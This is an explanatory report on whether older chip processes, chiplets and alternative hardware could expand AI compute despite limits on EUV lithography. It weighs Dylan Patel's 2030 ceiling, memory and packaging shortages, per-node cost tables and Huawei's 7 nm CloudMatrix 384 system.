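# Scaling AI compute without leading-edge fabs: older chip processes, chiplets and alternative hardware

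## Why leading-edge chip factories limit AI compute, and how a substitute is measured

AI compute is the stock of processors that train and run artificial-intelligence models. Engineers measure it in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations the hardware can do each second. The count depends on the number format, since a typical AI chip does about twice as many 8-bit operations (FP8) as 16-bit ones (FP16) in the same time. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design most AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all of them in its most advanced factories. Those factories depend on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and it builds fewer than a hundred a year.

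Forecasts of the period after AGI (AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do) often assume that compute will grow fast. That growth depends on a few leading-edge chip factories unless something else can supply it. Candidates include older factories, ways of joining many modest chips into one large one, and hardware that computes with analog currents, light or superconducting circuits.

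Manufacturers name each generation of their process, called a node, in nanometres, such as 28 nm, 7 nm or 3 nm. The number once described a feature on the chip but no longer does. The leading edge consists of the newest nodes in volume production, 5 nm and below. The industry calls 28 nm and older nodes "mature".

### From wafer to AI chip

A chip factory, or fab, builds circuits layer by layer on a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 mm across. It then cuts the wafer into small rectangular chips, called dies, and throws away those that fail testing. The share that works is the yield. To pattern each layer, the fab coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, projects the image of a stencil (the mask) onto it, and then etches or deposits material along the pattern. In a March 2026 interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel estimates that a 3 nm wafer needs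 about 70 of these lithography steps. Patel founded SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on the chip supply chain, and much of the argument below relies on his estimates.

Shorter wavelengths of light print finer lines. Most of the 70 steps use deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light, at 193 nm for the finer layers, but about 20 need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light at 13.5 nm. Fabs can in practice reach about the 7 nm node with DUV alone by exposing the same layer several times, but every leading-edge node outside China relies on EUV. An EUV machine exposes a field of at most 26 by 33 mm at a time, according to *TWINSCAN NXE:3600D*, ASML's description of one model, so no single die can exceed 858 mm².

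The logic die does the arithmetic, but it needs fast memory to be useful. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, placed beside the processor. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), a SemiAnalysis report, estimates that HBM uses roughly three times as much wafer area per bit as commodity DRAM, rising to nearly four times with the generation that arrives in 2026. The newest DRAM is also made with EUV, so makers of logic and memory chips compete for the same machines.

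Packaging joins the logic dies and the HBM stacks. TSMC's main method, CoWoS, places them side by side on a thin slice of silicon that carries the wiring between them, because ordinary packages cannot hold enough connections.

Adding chipmaking capacity takes time, partly because EUV machines are so complex to build. Each costs $300–400 million. A laser hits each droplet of tin three times to make it emit EUV light, which about 18 mirrors, most of them made by the German firm Carl Zeiss, direct to the mask and then the wafer. The mask and wafer move in opposite directions at accelerations of around 9 g and must align to within about a nanometre. ASML assembles and tests each machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer in several aircraft and tests it again, which takes many months. Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people, all highly specialised, work on the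 optics at Zeiss, and ASML relies on more than ten thousand suppliers.

Chipmakers and toolmakers are also wary of overbuilding after repeated gluts, and according to Patel, each firm in the supply chain builds somewhat less than its customers ask for. A fab to make a data centre's chips takes two to three years to build, whereas the data centre itself can be built in under a year.

### Patel's ceiling for 2030

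Patel used the supply of EUV machines to estimate a ceiling on AI compute. He measures compute in gigawatts, as data-centre operators do, with one gigawatt meaning as many chips as a site of that power can run. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that an Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip at the time, draws 1,700 W including cooling, networking and other overheads. At that rate, one gigawatt would run about 590,000 H100s.

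Patel estimates that a gigawatt of Rubin, the Nvidia generation that reaches customers from late 2026, takes about 55,000 wafers of 3 nm logic, 6,000 wafers of 5 nm logic and 170,000 wafers of DRAM. The 3 nm wafers need 20 EUV passes each, or 1.1 million in total. The 5 nm and DRAM wafers bring the total to about 2 million, which implies an average of about five passes for each of those wafers.

He then takes one EUV machine to expose 75 wafers an hour and to be running 90% of the time:

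75 wafers/hour × 0.9 × 8,760 hours ≈ 590,000 passes a year

Two million passes therefore occupy about 3.4 machines for a year, which Patel rounds to 3.5. Chipmakers already owned 250 to 300 EUV machines when he spoke. He expected ASML to make about 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and a little over 100 a year by the end of the decade, bringing the total to roughly 700 by 2030. At 3.5 machines per gigawatt, 700 machines would be enough for 200 GW of new AI chips a year.

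Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has talked of adding a gigawatt a week by 2030, which is a quarter of that amount. Patel thinks Anthropic and Google each need about as much as OpenAI, and Elon Musk has spoken of 100 GW a year of his own. Together these come to more than 250 GW a year, not counting chips for phones. The 3.5 machines needed for a gigawatt cost about $1.2 billion and the finished gigawatt about $50 billion, so money is not the obstacle.

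Some assumptions behind the figure of 200 GW a year are much weaker than others. Patel himself says that AI will not get every machine. He leaves out speed improvements "for simplicity's sake", counts a machine from 2020 the same as one from 2030, and assumes none are retired. He also holds the silicon needed per gigawatt at Rubin's level, though a gigawatt will provide more computing by 2030. Epoch AI found that the peak FLOP/s per watt of GPUs used for machine learning grew by a factor of about 1.28 a year between 2010 and 2024. The 200 GW figure is therefore a limit on chips of a certain kind, and only a loose limit on compute.

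The forecast of ASML's output has held up fairly well, though it was a little low. ASML (2026) put its capacity for standard EUV machines at around 65 in 2026, planned 30% more for 2027 and was looking into a further 30% for 2028. Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) works this out as about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028, so ASML could pass Patel's end-of-decade rate two years early. By October, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, had said that planned supply for 2027 and 2028 "will not fully meet the demand" and that the company was looking for ways to go beyond the second 30% increase (dpa-AFX, *ASML Q3 Profit Surges, Lifts FY26 Outlook*, 2026).

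The figure of 75 wafers an hour matters much more, and Patel offers no derivation for it. ASML's machines are rated far higher, at 160 wafers an hour for one model and over 220 for its successor, the NXE:3800E, according to the trade journalist Paul van Gerven. If every pass ran at 220, the ceiling would be close to 600 GW. But those ratings assume a fairly low dose of light, and chipmakers commonly use more on the finest layers, which slows the machines. A mixed fleet could therefore plausibly average well below its ratings, though a threefold gap is a lot to accept without evidence. The ratings are also rising. ASML plans a model for early 2027 that handles 260 wafers an hour, and it sells upgrades for existing machines. A 1,000-watt light source, described in heise online's *EUV Lithography*, should raise the rate to 330 an hour, but it won't be ready for mass production until around 2030,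 too late for most of the fleet in Patel's calculation.

The calculation is a chain of multiplications, so the effect of each assumption is easy to see. Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the rest of Patel's figures.

| Change | Ceiling in 2030 (GW a year) |
|---|---|
| None | 200 |
| Phones, PCs and other chips take half the machine time | 100 |
| ASML builds 65, then 85, then 110 machines a year to 2030 | 210–225 |
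| Every machine exposes 50% more wafers an hour | 300 |
| Another source supplies all the 3 nm logic | about 440 |

The last row is the relevant one for substitutes. If an older factory or a new kind of processor replaced every 3 nm wafer with no loss, the memory and the remaining 5 nm logic would still need about 0.9 million EUV passes per gigawatt, and the ceiling would a little more than double. To raise it further, a substitute would have to work without HBM, or memory makers would have to get more bits from each EUV pass. Memory makers hope to get those extra bits by building DRAM in three dimensions, which Patel expects around the end of the decade or early in the next.

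### Which input runs short

EUV machines set a ceiling for 2030, but something else was limiting production in 2026. By Patel's ratio, the 250 to 300 machines in place at the start of 2026 could support 70 to 85 GW a year, while he expected the United States to add about 20 GW of data-centre capacity that year. The two figures do not cover quite the same thing, because the rest of the world buys chips too and phones and PCs also use EUV, but the gap is too wide for those differences to explain. Patel also expects EUV machines to become the main limit only in 2028 or 2029.

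In 2024 Epoch AI expected electrical power to run short first and chip manufacturing second, with packaging and HBM as the bottlenecks within manufacturing. Its estimates for 2025 fit the forecast about manufacturing. The four largest designers of AI chips, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, took more than 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and of its HBM by value, but only about 12% of its 3 to 5 nm wafers.

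Epoch AI estimated these shares by inferring how many chips each company sold, mostly from revenue, and using each chip's specifications to convert those numbers into wafers, memory and packaging. It then divided the totals by estimated world supply of 3.2–3.5 million logic wafers, about $31.6 billion of HBM and 580,000–625,000 CoWoS wafers. It shifted the supply windows to allow for production time, since fabs finish the logic about 16 weeks before shipment and packaging follows about eight weeks later. Because the inputs are uncertain, Epoch AI ran the calculation many times over ranges of values. An error large enough to close a gap between 12% and 90% seems very unlikely.

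The two high shares are weak evidence that HBM and CoWoS were scarce, because hardly anyone outside AI buys either, and the AI designers would take most of both even in a glut. Buyers' behavior is better evidence. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes HBM suppliers as effectively sold out, with customers reportedly offering to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, the largest supplier, and for the EUV machines to go in them. The low share for logic is informative because phone and PC makers were using the other 88% or so, and an AI company that wanted more could outbid them without waiting for a new fab.

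A substitute for leading-edge logic would therefore have added almost nothing in 2025, because extra processor dies from an older factory would have needed the same scarce high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and packaging capacity. Only a processor that needed neither would have avoided both shortages. Some alternative designs do work without HBM.

Packaging was the tightest input in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC's capacity for CoWoS packaging rose from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 two years later, and the shortage eased, although the four designers still take 80–85% of that capacity. Memory then became the main limit, and Epoch AI expects it to remain a limit through 2027.

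Logic also became a constraint in 2026, when the main AI chip families all moved to TSMC's 3 nm node at once. Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI accelerators, with the central processors and networking chips around them, take just under 60% of 3 nm output in 2026 and will take 86% in 2027. These shares are not comparable with Epoch AI's 12%, which also covers 5 nm and leaves out the supporting chips, but the increase leaves less capacity for AI chip makers to win by outbidding phone makers. TSMC cannot add capacity quickly because it has no finished cleanrooms to put new equipment in. Chiam and colleagues also estimate that a quarter of the phone makers' 3 nm wafers in 2026 would make about 0.7 million more Rubin GPUs, if enough HBM were available.

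Much of this evidence comes from SemiAnalysis, so Patel and Chiam et al. should count as one source. TSMC's own statements support it. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* quotes the company's chief executive, C.C. Wei, saying in January 2026 that when he asked cloud companies about electricity, they told him "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck". On its 15 October earnings call, TSMC forecast that supply would be tighter in 2027 than in 2026 and said that the supply of chipmaking equipment was also tight, according to 박 (2026) in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*. TSMC has announced an extra 3 nm fab in Tainan, but volume production there is due to start only in the first half of 2028, according to an account of the same call by 张 (2026), *台积电法说会*. TSMC has reasons to overstate demand, but it is spending $60–64 billion in 2026 based on that forecast.

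### Three tests for a substitute

A substitute for leading-edge chips will be worse in some way, and how much that matters depends on what is scarce at the time. Three quantities are enough for most comparisons.

Compute per wafer is the FLOP/s obtained from one processed wafer, after yield:

compute per wafer = dies per wafer × yield × FLOP/s per die

A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 mm², enough in theory for 82 dies of the maximum size, but fewer fit in practice because the dies are rectangular and the wafer is round. Older nodes fit fewer transistors into each die, so the chips from each wafer do less arithmetic. This matters a lot when wafers or cleanroom space are short, but much less when a country has idle old factories, because their wafers have few other uses. When EUV machines are the scarce input, the useful measure is compute per EUV pass, and chips made without EUV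 need no time on those machines.

Energy per operation is the number of joules the hardware uses for one arithmetic operation. The figure has to state whether it covers the chip alone or the whole installation. An H100 draws 700 W and performs about 10¹⁵ FP16 operations a second, which gives 0.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation for the chip alone. The whole installation draws 1,700 W per H100, which gives 1.7 picojoules. A substitute chip that uses a third of the energy may save little overall if cooling, memory and networking use more.

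When electricity is short, energy efficiency determines whether older chips are worth running. Otherwise, energy is mostly a cost. As a hypothetical example, an old fab might make twice as many wafers as a leading-edge fab, with a quarter of the compute on each wafer and chips that use three times the energy per operation. Its chips would add 50% to total compute and draw 1.5 times as much power as the leading-edge chips. That is a large gain if there is spare power. But if the power supply is fixed, each watt diverted to the old chips does a third of the work it would have done in the new ones, so the old chips are not worth running. Gigawatts are also a poor unit for comparing routes because less efficient chips need more power for the same amount of computing.

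Interconnect bandwidth is the rate at which data moves within a chip, between chips, and between racks of them. Large models do not fit on one chip. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, split its model over 160 GPUs to serve its users, on Patel's account, and all of them exchange data continually. Patel describes a steep ladder of speeds:

- tens to hundreds of terabytes a second inside a chip;
- about one terabyte a second between chips in the same rack;
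- roughly a tenth of that between racks.

The same problem arises at the edge of the die, where the memory connects. An HBM4 stack moves about 2.5 terabytes a second across 11 to 13 mm of edge. Ordinary DDR5 memory moves 64 to 128 gigabytes a second over the same length. Reading 100 gigabytes of model weights once would take 0.04 seconds through HBM4 and at least 0.8 seconds through DDR5, and the arithmetic units would be idle during that time.

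Put together, for a fleet with *W* wafers and *P* watts available, compute per wafer *c* and energy per operation *e*:

usable compute = *u* × the smaller of (*W* × *c*) and (*P* ÷ *e*)

Here *u* is the fraction of time the processors spend working rather than waiting for data. Poor interconnect lowers *u*. Older nodes tend to lower it too, because each die has less compute, so a model has to be spread over more chips and more of its traffic goes over slow links.

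How far *u* falls depends on the job. Independent tasks that each fit on a few chips barely use the slow links, and jobs that can wait lose less than live conversations do. Patel estimates that Anthropic could cut the price of its Opus 4.6 model four- to fivefold by running it at about half speed, but says it doesn't because nobody wants a slow model. That may be true of customers in early 2026, who were paying for quick answers, but a laboratory with thousands of experiments to run and no other chips available might well choose differently.

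## Returning 7 nm and older factories to AI chips

Older factories are the most obvious substitute for leading-edge ones because they already exist and can make chips without EUV. In the interview that the 200 GW ceiling comes from, host Dwarkesh Patel asked why the industry could not go back to 7 nm if EUV machines ran short.

Dwarkesh started from Nvidia's A100, a 7 nm chip that performs 312 trillion FP16 operations a second. Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H100's, performs a little over 1,000 trillion per die. He estimated the gap at about threefold and suspected that much of it came from better chip design, which engineers could repeat on 7 nm. He guessed that 7 nm lines might produce about 150,000 wafers a month, as many as 3 nm lines, and that each wafer might be worth half a 3 nm wafer. He suggested that this could add 50 to 100 GW.

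Dwarkesh's estimate looks too high even on these assumptions. At Patel's ratio of 55,000 wafers of 3 nm logic per gigawatt, 1.8 million wafers a year would supply about 33 GW if they were 3 nm wafers, and 16 GW after the 50% discount. Dwarkesh did not say how many years he meant, but reaching the bottom of his range would take at least three.

Patel said the industry might "go crazy enough" to return 7 nm and older factories to AI chips, because the extra compute could be worth the higher cost and power. But he thought this unlikely on a large scale, and he objected to judging chips by FLOP/s.

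### Number formats and slow links

Part of the objection concerns number formats. Nvidia designed the A100 around FP16, Hopper around FP8, and Rubin mostly around 4-bit and 6-bit numbers, so an FP16 comparison misses much of what the newer chips do best. IFP, a Washington think tank, also finds Blackwell far ahead of Hopper per chip when FP4 performance is included. This is a good reason not to restart production of the A100 itself, but a weaker argument against 7 nm, because a new 7 nm chip could also have 4-bit and 8-bit arithmetic units.

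Patel concedes this but says the gap would still be much larger than the difference in FLOP/s, because models run across many chips at once. Data moves at least ten times more slowly between chips than inside one, and ten times more slowly again between racks. Circuits must also convert the data into a fast serial signal to send it between chips and convert it back on arrival, which takes time and energy.

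Suppose a model needs the computing power of one rack of new chips, and each old chip does a third as much. The model would then need three racks of old chips, and some traffic that would have stayed inside one rack would travel between racks, over links ten times slower. This communication slowdown adds to the loss from each chip's lower FLOP/s.

As evidence, Patel compares Hopper and Blackwell at serving two large Chinese models, DeepSeek and Kimi K2.5, at 100 tokens (word fragments) a second. The chips' FLOP/s differ by a factor of two or three, but he estimates that their performance differs by a factor of about 20, with well-optimised software on both. Blackwell's advantage at 4 bits explains little of this gap, because both models use 8-bit numbers.

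### What the 20-fold gap measures

Hopper and Blackwell are both made on TSMC's 5 nm family of processes, as Patel points out, so the process cannot explain the 20-fold gap. The gap must come from the design of the whole system: faster links, more memory bandwidth, two dies in a package, and more chips connected to one another in a rack.

Nvidia got a 20-fold improvement without moving to a new node. This supports Patel's claim that peak FLOP/s are a poor guide to performance, and it means that an unmodified A100 would probably fall much further behind than threefold. It also supports Dwarkesh's hunch that design accounts for much of the progress. A new 7 nm system could use some of the same improvements.

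The main disagreement is over how many of them would carry over. Patel says that some of what Nvidia does with Rubin on 3 nm is "simply not possible" on 7 nm, even in a new chip, but he doesn't list examples or estimate the loss. His comparison also depends on the speed he chose. At 100 tokens a second, a system has 10 milliseconds to produce each token, and in that time data must cross every link between the chips that share the model. A system can serve fewer users at once as it nears its top speed, so the ratio between a faster and a slower system becomes very large near the slower one's limit. For jobs that can wait, the gap is probably much smaller than 20-fold.

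Larger packages, with more dies joined by fast connections, would recover some of the lost speed. Patel responds that chipmakers can do the same with 3 nm dies. This objection would be decisive if they could get enough 3 nm dies. But if EUV machines limit the supply, some large packages may have to use 7 nm dies or not be built.

### What a smaller node provides

The table below compares manufacturing processes separately from chip designs, to help show the disadvantages of returning to 7 nm. It uses estimates of wafer prices and peak transistor densities that the website Live in the Future compiled from the trade press, chipmakers' publications and a consultancy, International Business Strategies. It also uses estimates from *Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, of the power that the same circuit draws on different nodes.

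| Node | Wafer price | Transistors per mm² (millions) | Cost per billion transistors | Power for the same circuit (12 nm = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | $3,000 | 15 | $2.77 | – |
| 16 nm | $4,600 | 29 | $2.25 | 1.29 |
| 7 nm | $10,000 | 91 | $1.55 | 0.61 |
| 5 nm | $16,000 | 171 | $1.32 | 0.43 |
| 3 nm | $20,000 | 292 | $0.97 | 0.43 |
| 2 nm | $30,000 | 359 | $1.18 | – |

Transistor density rose 19-fold from 28 nm to 3 nm, while the price of a wafer rose less than sevenfold, so each transistor became cheaper. At 2 nm, the wafer price rises by half but density rises by less than a quarter, so each transistor becomes more expensive. HWCooling's *TSMC’s 1.6nm chips will be unprecedentedly expensive* reports similar prices from the Taiwanese press, and a possible price of $45,000 for a 1.6 nm wafer.

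Other estimates have the fall in cost ending earlier. The magazine Asterisk, also using figures from International Business Strategies, reported in 2023 that the cost per transistor had stopped falling at 28 nm, in 2011. Part of the disagreement is probably about density, because real chips don't reach the peak values. Patel and Ahmad (2022) noted in an earlier SemiAnalysis report, *TSMC’s 3nm Conundrum, Does It Even Make Sense?*, that TSMC had advertised 1.84 times the logic density for 5 nm over 7 nm, but the actual gain was closer to 1.52. They estimated that a typical chip on N3E, TSMC's main 3 nm process, would be only 1.3 times as dense as on 5 nm. With wafers costing about 35% more, that leaves the cost per transistor flat.

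Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, estimates that a billion transistors on a large AI die cost about $5.40 at 5 nm and will cost about $11 at 1.6 nm. He is more confident that the cost is rising than he is of the exact amounts. Nobody in this group expects transistors to get cheaper beyond 3 nm, so an older node no longer costs much more per transistor.

Dwarkesh's 50% discount is consistent with Patel and Ahmad's two practical density gains, 1.52 and 1.3, which multiply to about two. Peak densities imply a larger discount, because a 7 nm wafer would hold only 31% as many transistors as a 3 nm wafer. If each 7 nm wafer counts as 31% to 50% of a 3 nm wafer, the 1.8 million wafers would be worth roughly 10 to 16 GW a year of Rubin systems, before any loss from slower links.

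AI chips hold data close to their arithmetic units in SRAM, which takes up a large part of the die and has almost stopped shrinking. A newer node therefore helps less when SRAM fills more of the die. Patel and Ahmad report an SRAM cell of 0.021 square micrometres on both 5 nm and N3E. At 2 nm, TSMC and Intel promise a little under 20% more SRAM in the same area, according to the blog post *The pace of progress, 4 years later*. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) reports that the energy needed to store data on a chip has also been falling more slowly lately.

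The biggest disadvantage of older nodes is their energy use. The same circuit draws three times as much power on 16 nm as on 5 nm. TSMC claimed that moving from 7 nm to 5 nm cuts power by 30% at the same speed, which agrees with the table. It initially claimed a further 27% reduction for 3 nm, but *Defying Moore* shows no improvement.

### How much of the gain reaches an AI chip

More and faster transistors speed up only the part of the work that arithmetic holds back. *Defying Moore* sorts the operations in a model into three groups, according to whether arithmetic, memory bandwidth or delays in fetching data limit them. If these groups take shares *r*c, *r*b and *r*l of the running time, and a new node speeds them up by *s*c, *s*b and *s*l, the overall gain is:

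speedup = 1 ÷ (*r*b/*s*b + *r*c/*s*c + *r*l/*s*l)

Moving from 12 nm to 3 nm fits about 6.7 times as many arithmetic units on a die of the same size and runs them about 2.2 times as fast, so *s*c is 14.5. The study leaves memory bandwidth unchanged, so *s*b is 1, because designers can attach HBM to a chip on any of these nodes. It takes *s*l to be a power of the gain in area, and the square root gives 2.6. For large language models it puts *r*c at 0.64 and *r*l at 0.10, which leaves 0.26 for *r*b:

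speedup = 1 ÷ (0.26 + 0.044 + 0.039) ≈ 2.9

Three quarters of the remaining time is spent waiting for memory. The same method gives a gain of only 1.45 times from 7 nm to 3 nm. Compared with measurements of the A100 (7 nm) and its 12 nm predecessor, the model was fairly accurate for BERT, an early language model, predicting a speedup of 2.3 times when the measured speedup was 2.1. It was less accurate for a recommendation system, predicting 1.8 when the measured speedup was 1.2.

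The 1.45 figure was calculated with the same memory on both chips. If Nvidia could buy more HBM, it would put more on a 3 nm chip, and the newer node would gain more with the extra bandwidth. Equal memory is a more realistic assumption while HBM is scarce. The study also covers single machines, so it provides little evidence about slow links between hundreds of chips, which are Patel's main concern. The 1.45 measures only speed and doesn't account for the older chip's higher power use.

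The other half of the study examines how much design alone can improve performance, using a 12 nm AI processor called Galileo. Galileo omits the hardware that graphics chips carry for other work and reuses data on the die instead of fetching it from memory again. In simulation, a 498 mm² version with two HBM stacks ran models 2.5 times as fast as the much larger A100, which has five stacks. It trained them 2.2 times as fast, and its power efficiency was six to seven times as high. A version of nearly the maximum die size was only 1.4 times as fast as the 5 nm H100 at running models and 1.1 times as fast at training them, and it was slower at training BERT.

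Nobody has built Galileo, and simulations of new chips rarely include the software problems and design compromises of a finished product. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that a 12 nm chip could match an H100, but better evidence that a 7 nm chip designed today would beat the A100 by a wide margin. The study estimates that going from circuit description to working chip takes about 18 months, which is less time than it takes to build a fab.

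Prices of real chips also show how much design matters. Epoch AI finds that the H100, at $34,000, performs 17 times as much computation per dollar as Nvidia's 2016 P100, which cost $5,700. The P100 was a 16 nm chip, and according to the table above, transistors became only 1.7 times cheaper between 16 nm and 5 nm. The remaining factor of ten must come mostly from design and number formats, though changes in Nvidia's profit margins make the exact split uncertain.

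However, Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* analysed 1,948 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021 and found that transistor size and the number of cores explained nearly all the growth in their speed. Designers add cores mainly because smaller transistors leave room for them. But the analysis covers 32-bit arithmetic (FP32) and leaves out the units that do most of the arithmetic in AI, so it misses the design changes that matter most here.

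The evidence on energy is thinner. *The pace of progress, 4 years later* estimates that chips improved about 2.9-fold in operations per joule in four years, at fixed number formats, but this is a rough figure that its author got from the AI model Claude. The move from 7 nm to 5 nm would explain a factor of about 1.4, leaving a factor of about two for design. If that is right, a new 7 nm chip could gain more efficiency from better design than it would lose by staying at 7 nm.

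### The 2020 cost model

Saif Khan and Alexander Mann made the best-known attempt to put a cost on older nodes. In 2020, Khan and Mann, in *AI Chips*, a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, estimated what a foundry would charge for the same chip on each node. CSET's *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs 17000* gives these figures:

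| | 16/12 nm | 10 nm | 7 nm | 5 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital invested per wafer of yearly capacity | $11,220 | $13,169 | $14,267 | $16,746 |
| Price per wafer | $3,984 | $5,992 | $9,346 | $16,988 |
| Price per chip | $331 | $274 | $233 | $238 |

Dividing the wafer price by the chip price gives about 12 chips per wafer at 16 nm and 71 at 5 nm. The modelled chip therefore has the same number of transistors on every node and takes up six times as much wafer at 16 nm as at 5 nm. At 16 nm each chip uses nearly 6,000 mm² of wafer, including waste, so a manufacturer would have to split it over several dies. The model does not seem to include the cost of joining them.

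Khan and Mann derived wafer prices from spending on equipment. At every node, the price is almost exactly four times the capital used up per wafer, so their table cannot show whether foundries earn different margins on old and new lines. The prices have still held up well, as Live in the Future's estimates for 7 nm and 5 nm are within 10% of them.

The silicon for the 16 nm chip cost 39% more than for the 5 nm one, but electricity made the difference much larger. According to CSET's summary of *AI Chips*, the energy use of older AI chips raised overall costs and slowdowns to at least ten times those of the newest chips. *AI Chips* concluded that it was "virtually impossible" to develop leading AI without the newest chips. This conclusion assumes a buyer could get as many new chips as it wanted at the foundry's price.

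### The same computation on four nodes

The calculation is easy to redo with newer prices. It starts with the work one H100 does running all year, about 3 × 10²² FP16 operations, and assumes engineers could make an equivalent circuit on any node.

An H100 has 80 billion transistors. Bajarin's $5.40 per billion at 5 nm is about four times Live in the Future's $1.32, because large dies waste the edge of the wafer, lose more to defects and don't reach peak density. Applying the same factor of four to every node, and spreading the cost over five years, gives:

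silicon cost per year = 80 × 4 × (cost per billion transistors) ÷ 5

The power draw on 16 nm and 7 nm is the H100's 1,700 W, including overheads, scaled by the power column above. The example assumes that 3 nm achieves TSMC's 27% power saving and that 28 nm draws twice as much power as 16 nm. It also assumes electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly what American industry pays. The 16 nm figures stand in for 14 nm, which belongs to the same generation.

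| Node | Power draw | Silicon per year | Electricity per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | 10.2 kW | $180 | $7,150 | $7,330 |
| 14 nm | 5.1 kW | $140 | $3,570 | $3,710 |
| 7 nm | 2.4 kW | $100 | $1,690 | $1,790 |
| 3 nm | 1.2 kW | $60 | $870 | $930 |

The 28 nm version costs about eight times as much as the 3 nm one, close to the tenfold penalty from 2020, but the 7 nm version costs only about twice as much. Electricity makes up more than 90% of every total, so changes in wafer prices would have little effect. The wafer prices for older nodes are rough, and a fab that has paid off its equipment might charge less. A SemiWiki post also relays press reports of a 5–10% rise in TSMC's prices below 5 nm.

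At these prices, an older node is more expensive whatever electricity costs, because the older chip costs more in both silicon and power. Even if 7 nm wafers were free, electricity would have to cost less than 0.6 cents per kilowatt-hour for the older chips to be cheaper. Patel's ratio of 55,000 wafers per gigawatt implies more than four times as much spending on 3 nm silicon per watt as in this example, partly because his count includes central processors and networking chips. That would raise the threshold to just under 3 cents, still less than almost any data centre pays.

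### When an older chip pays

Buyers in 2026 cannot get all the new chips they want at the foundry's price, so the older chip has to compete with a scarcity price. Patel estimates that an H100 costs $1.40 an hour to deploy over five years and would now rent for about $1 if newer chips were plentiful. Yet some AI laboratories have signed two- to three-year contracts at up to $2.40, which implies a shortage premium of up to about $1.40 an hour. CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, likewise finds that demand has more than offset the fall in prices that better chips should have brought. It relies partly on SemiAnalysis data, so its finding is not fully independent of Patel's figures.

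Older chips also need a bigger data centre because they draw more power. If the building and its electrical and cooling equipment cost $12 billion per gigawatt and last 15 years, each extra kilowatt costs $800 a year, slightly more than the electricity to supply it. The table below adds this to the costs above and compares each node with 3 nm, per hour of H100-equivalent work.

| Node | Premium needed for the older chip to pay | Highest electricity price it can bear at a $1.40 premium |
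|---|---|---|
| 7 nm | $0.20 an hour | $1.10 per kWh |
| 14 nm | $0.67 an hour | $0.27 per kWh |
| 28 nm | $1.55 an hour | $0.06 per kWh |

By this estimate, 7 nm and 14 nm chips would both have been worth running in 2026, but 28 nm chips only with very cheap electricity.

But the table assumes that the rest of the system costs the same per unit of computing on every node, which is the weakest part of the case for older nodes. After electricity and the building, about $1.10 of the H100's $1.40 an hour remains for the chip, HBM, server, networking and staff. At peak densities, the same work needs 3.2 times as much die area on 7 nm as on 3 nm, ten times as much on 14 nm and 19 times as much on 28 nm. If those costs grew in proportion to die area, the premium needed would be about $1.60 an hour for 7 nm, $6.50 for 14 nm and $13 for 28 nm, and none of the three would be economical.

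Other costs grow with the number of dies, but less than proportionally. More dies require more packages, servers and links, but HBM needs depend more on the model than on the number of dies, and much of an H100's price is Nvidia's profit, which a maker of older chips could forgo. At a premium of $1.40, a 7 nm system breaks even if its other costs grow by up to about five-sixths of the proportional amount. For a 14 nm system, the limit is only about an eighth, so it would need a design with far less equipment around each die.

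Waiting for data makes this harder. If slow links leave 7 nm chips idle for a third of the time that 3 nm chips would spend working, the operator needs 50% more systems, and nearly all costs rise by the same proportion. In the simple case above, that alone raises the premium a 7 nm chip needs from $0.20 to almost $1 an hour. If electricity is short, no premium on chips helps, because the 7 nm system needs about twice the power for the same work.

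## Huawei's CloudMatrix 384: many 7 nm chips joined by optical links

The case for 7 nm chips depends on how much extra equipment the additional dies need and how much time they lose to slow links, both of which are hard to estimate on paper. The CloudMatrix 384, built by the Chinese phone and telecoms equipment maker Huawei, gives some evidence on these questions. American export controls keep Huawei from ordering chips at leading-edge foundries, so in 2025 it joined 384 of its 7 nm Ascend 910C processors into one machine. The system is the largest real attempt so far to make up for an older process by using more chips.

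### One network across 16 racks

Each Ascend 910C package holds two identical logic dies and eight stacks of HBM. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin et al., 2025) describes how Huawei connects these packages. Each server holds eight packages, four ordinary processors and seven switch chips that route data between the chips. The system has 48 servers in 12 racks, and four more racks hold only switches. Each server has as much bandwidth to the switch racks as its own chips have to each other, so all 384 packages can exchange data at full speed at once. Zuo and colleagues, who work at Huawei and the Chinese AI company SiliconFlow, report that bandwidth between servers is less than 3% lower than within a server.

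Nvidia's competing system, the GB200 NVL72, connects 72 Blackwell GPUs inside a single rack with copper cables. Copper carries signals this fast for only a metre or two, so CloudMatrix, which spans 16 racks, needs optical fibre. A transceiver, a module plugged in at each end of a fibre, turns electrical signals into laser light and back again. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, count 6,912 transceivers of 400 gigabits a second each, or 18 for every package. They describe the system as entirely optical, while Epoch AI says that Huawei uses copper within racks and optical links between them.

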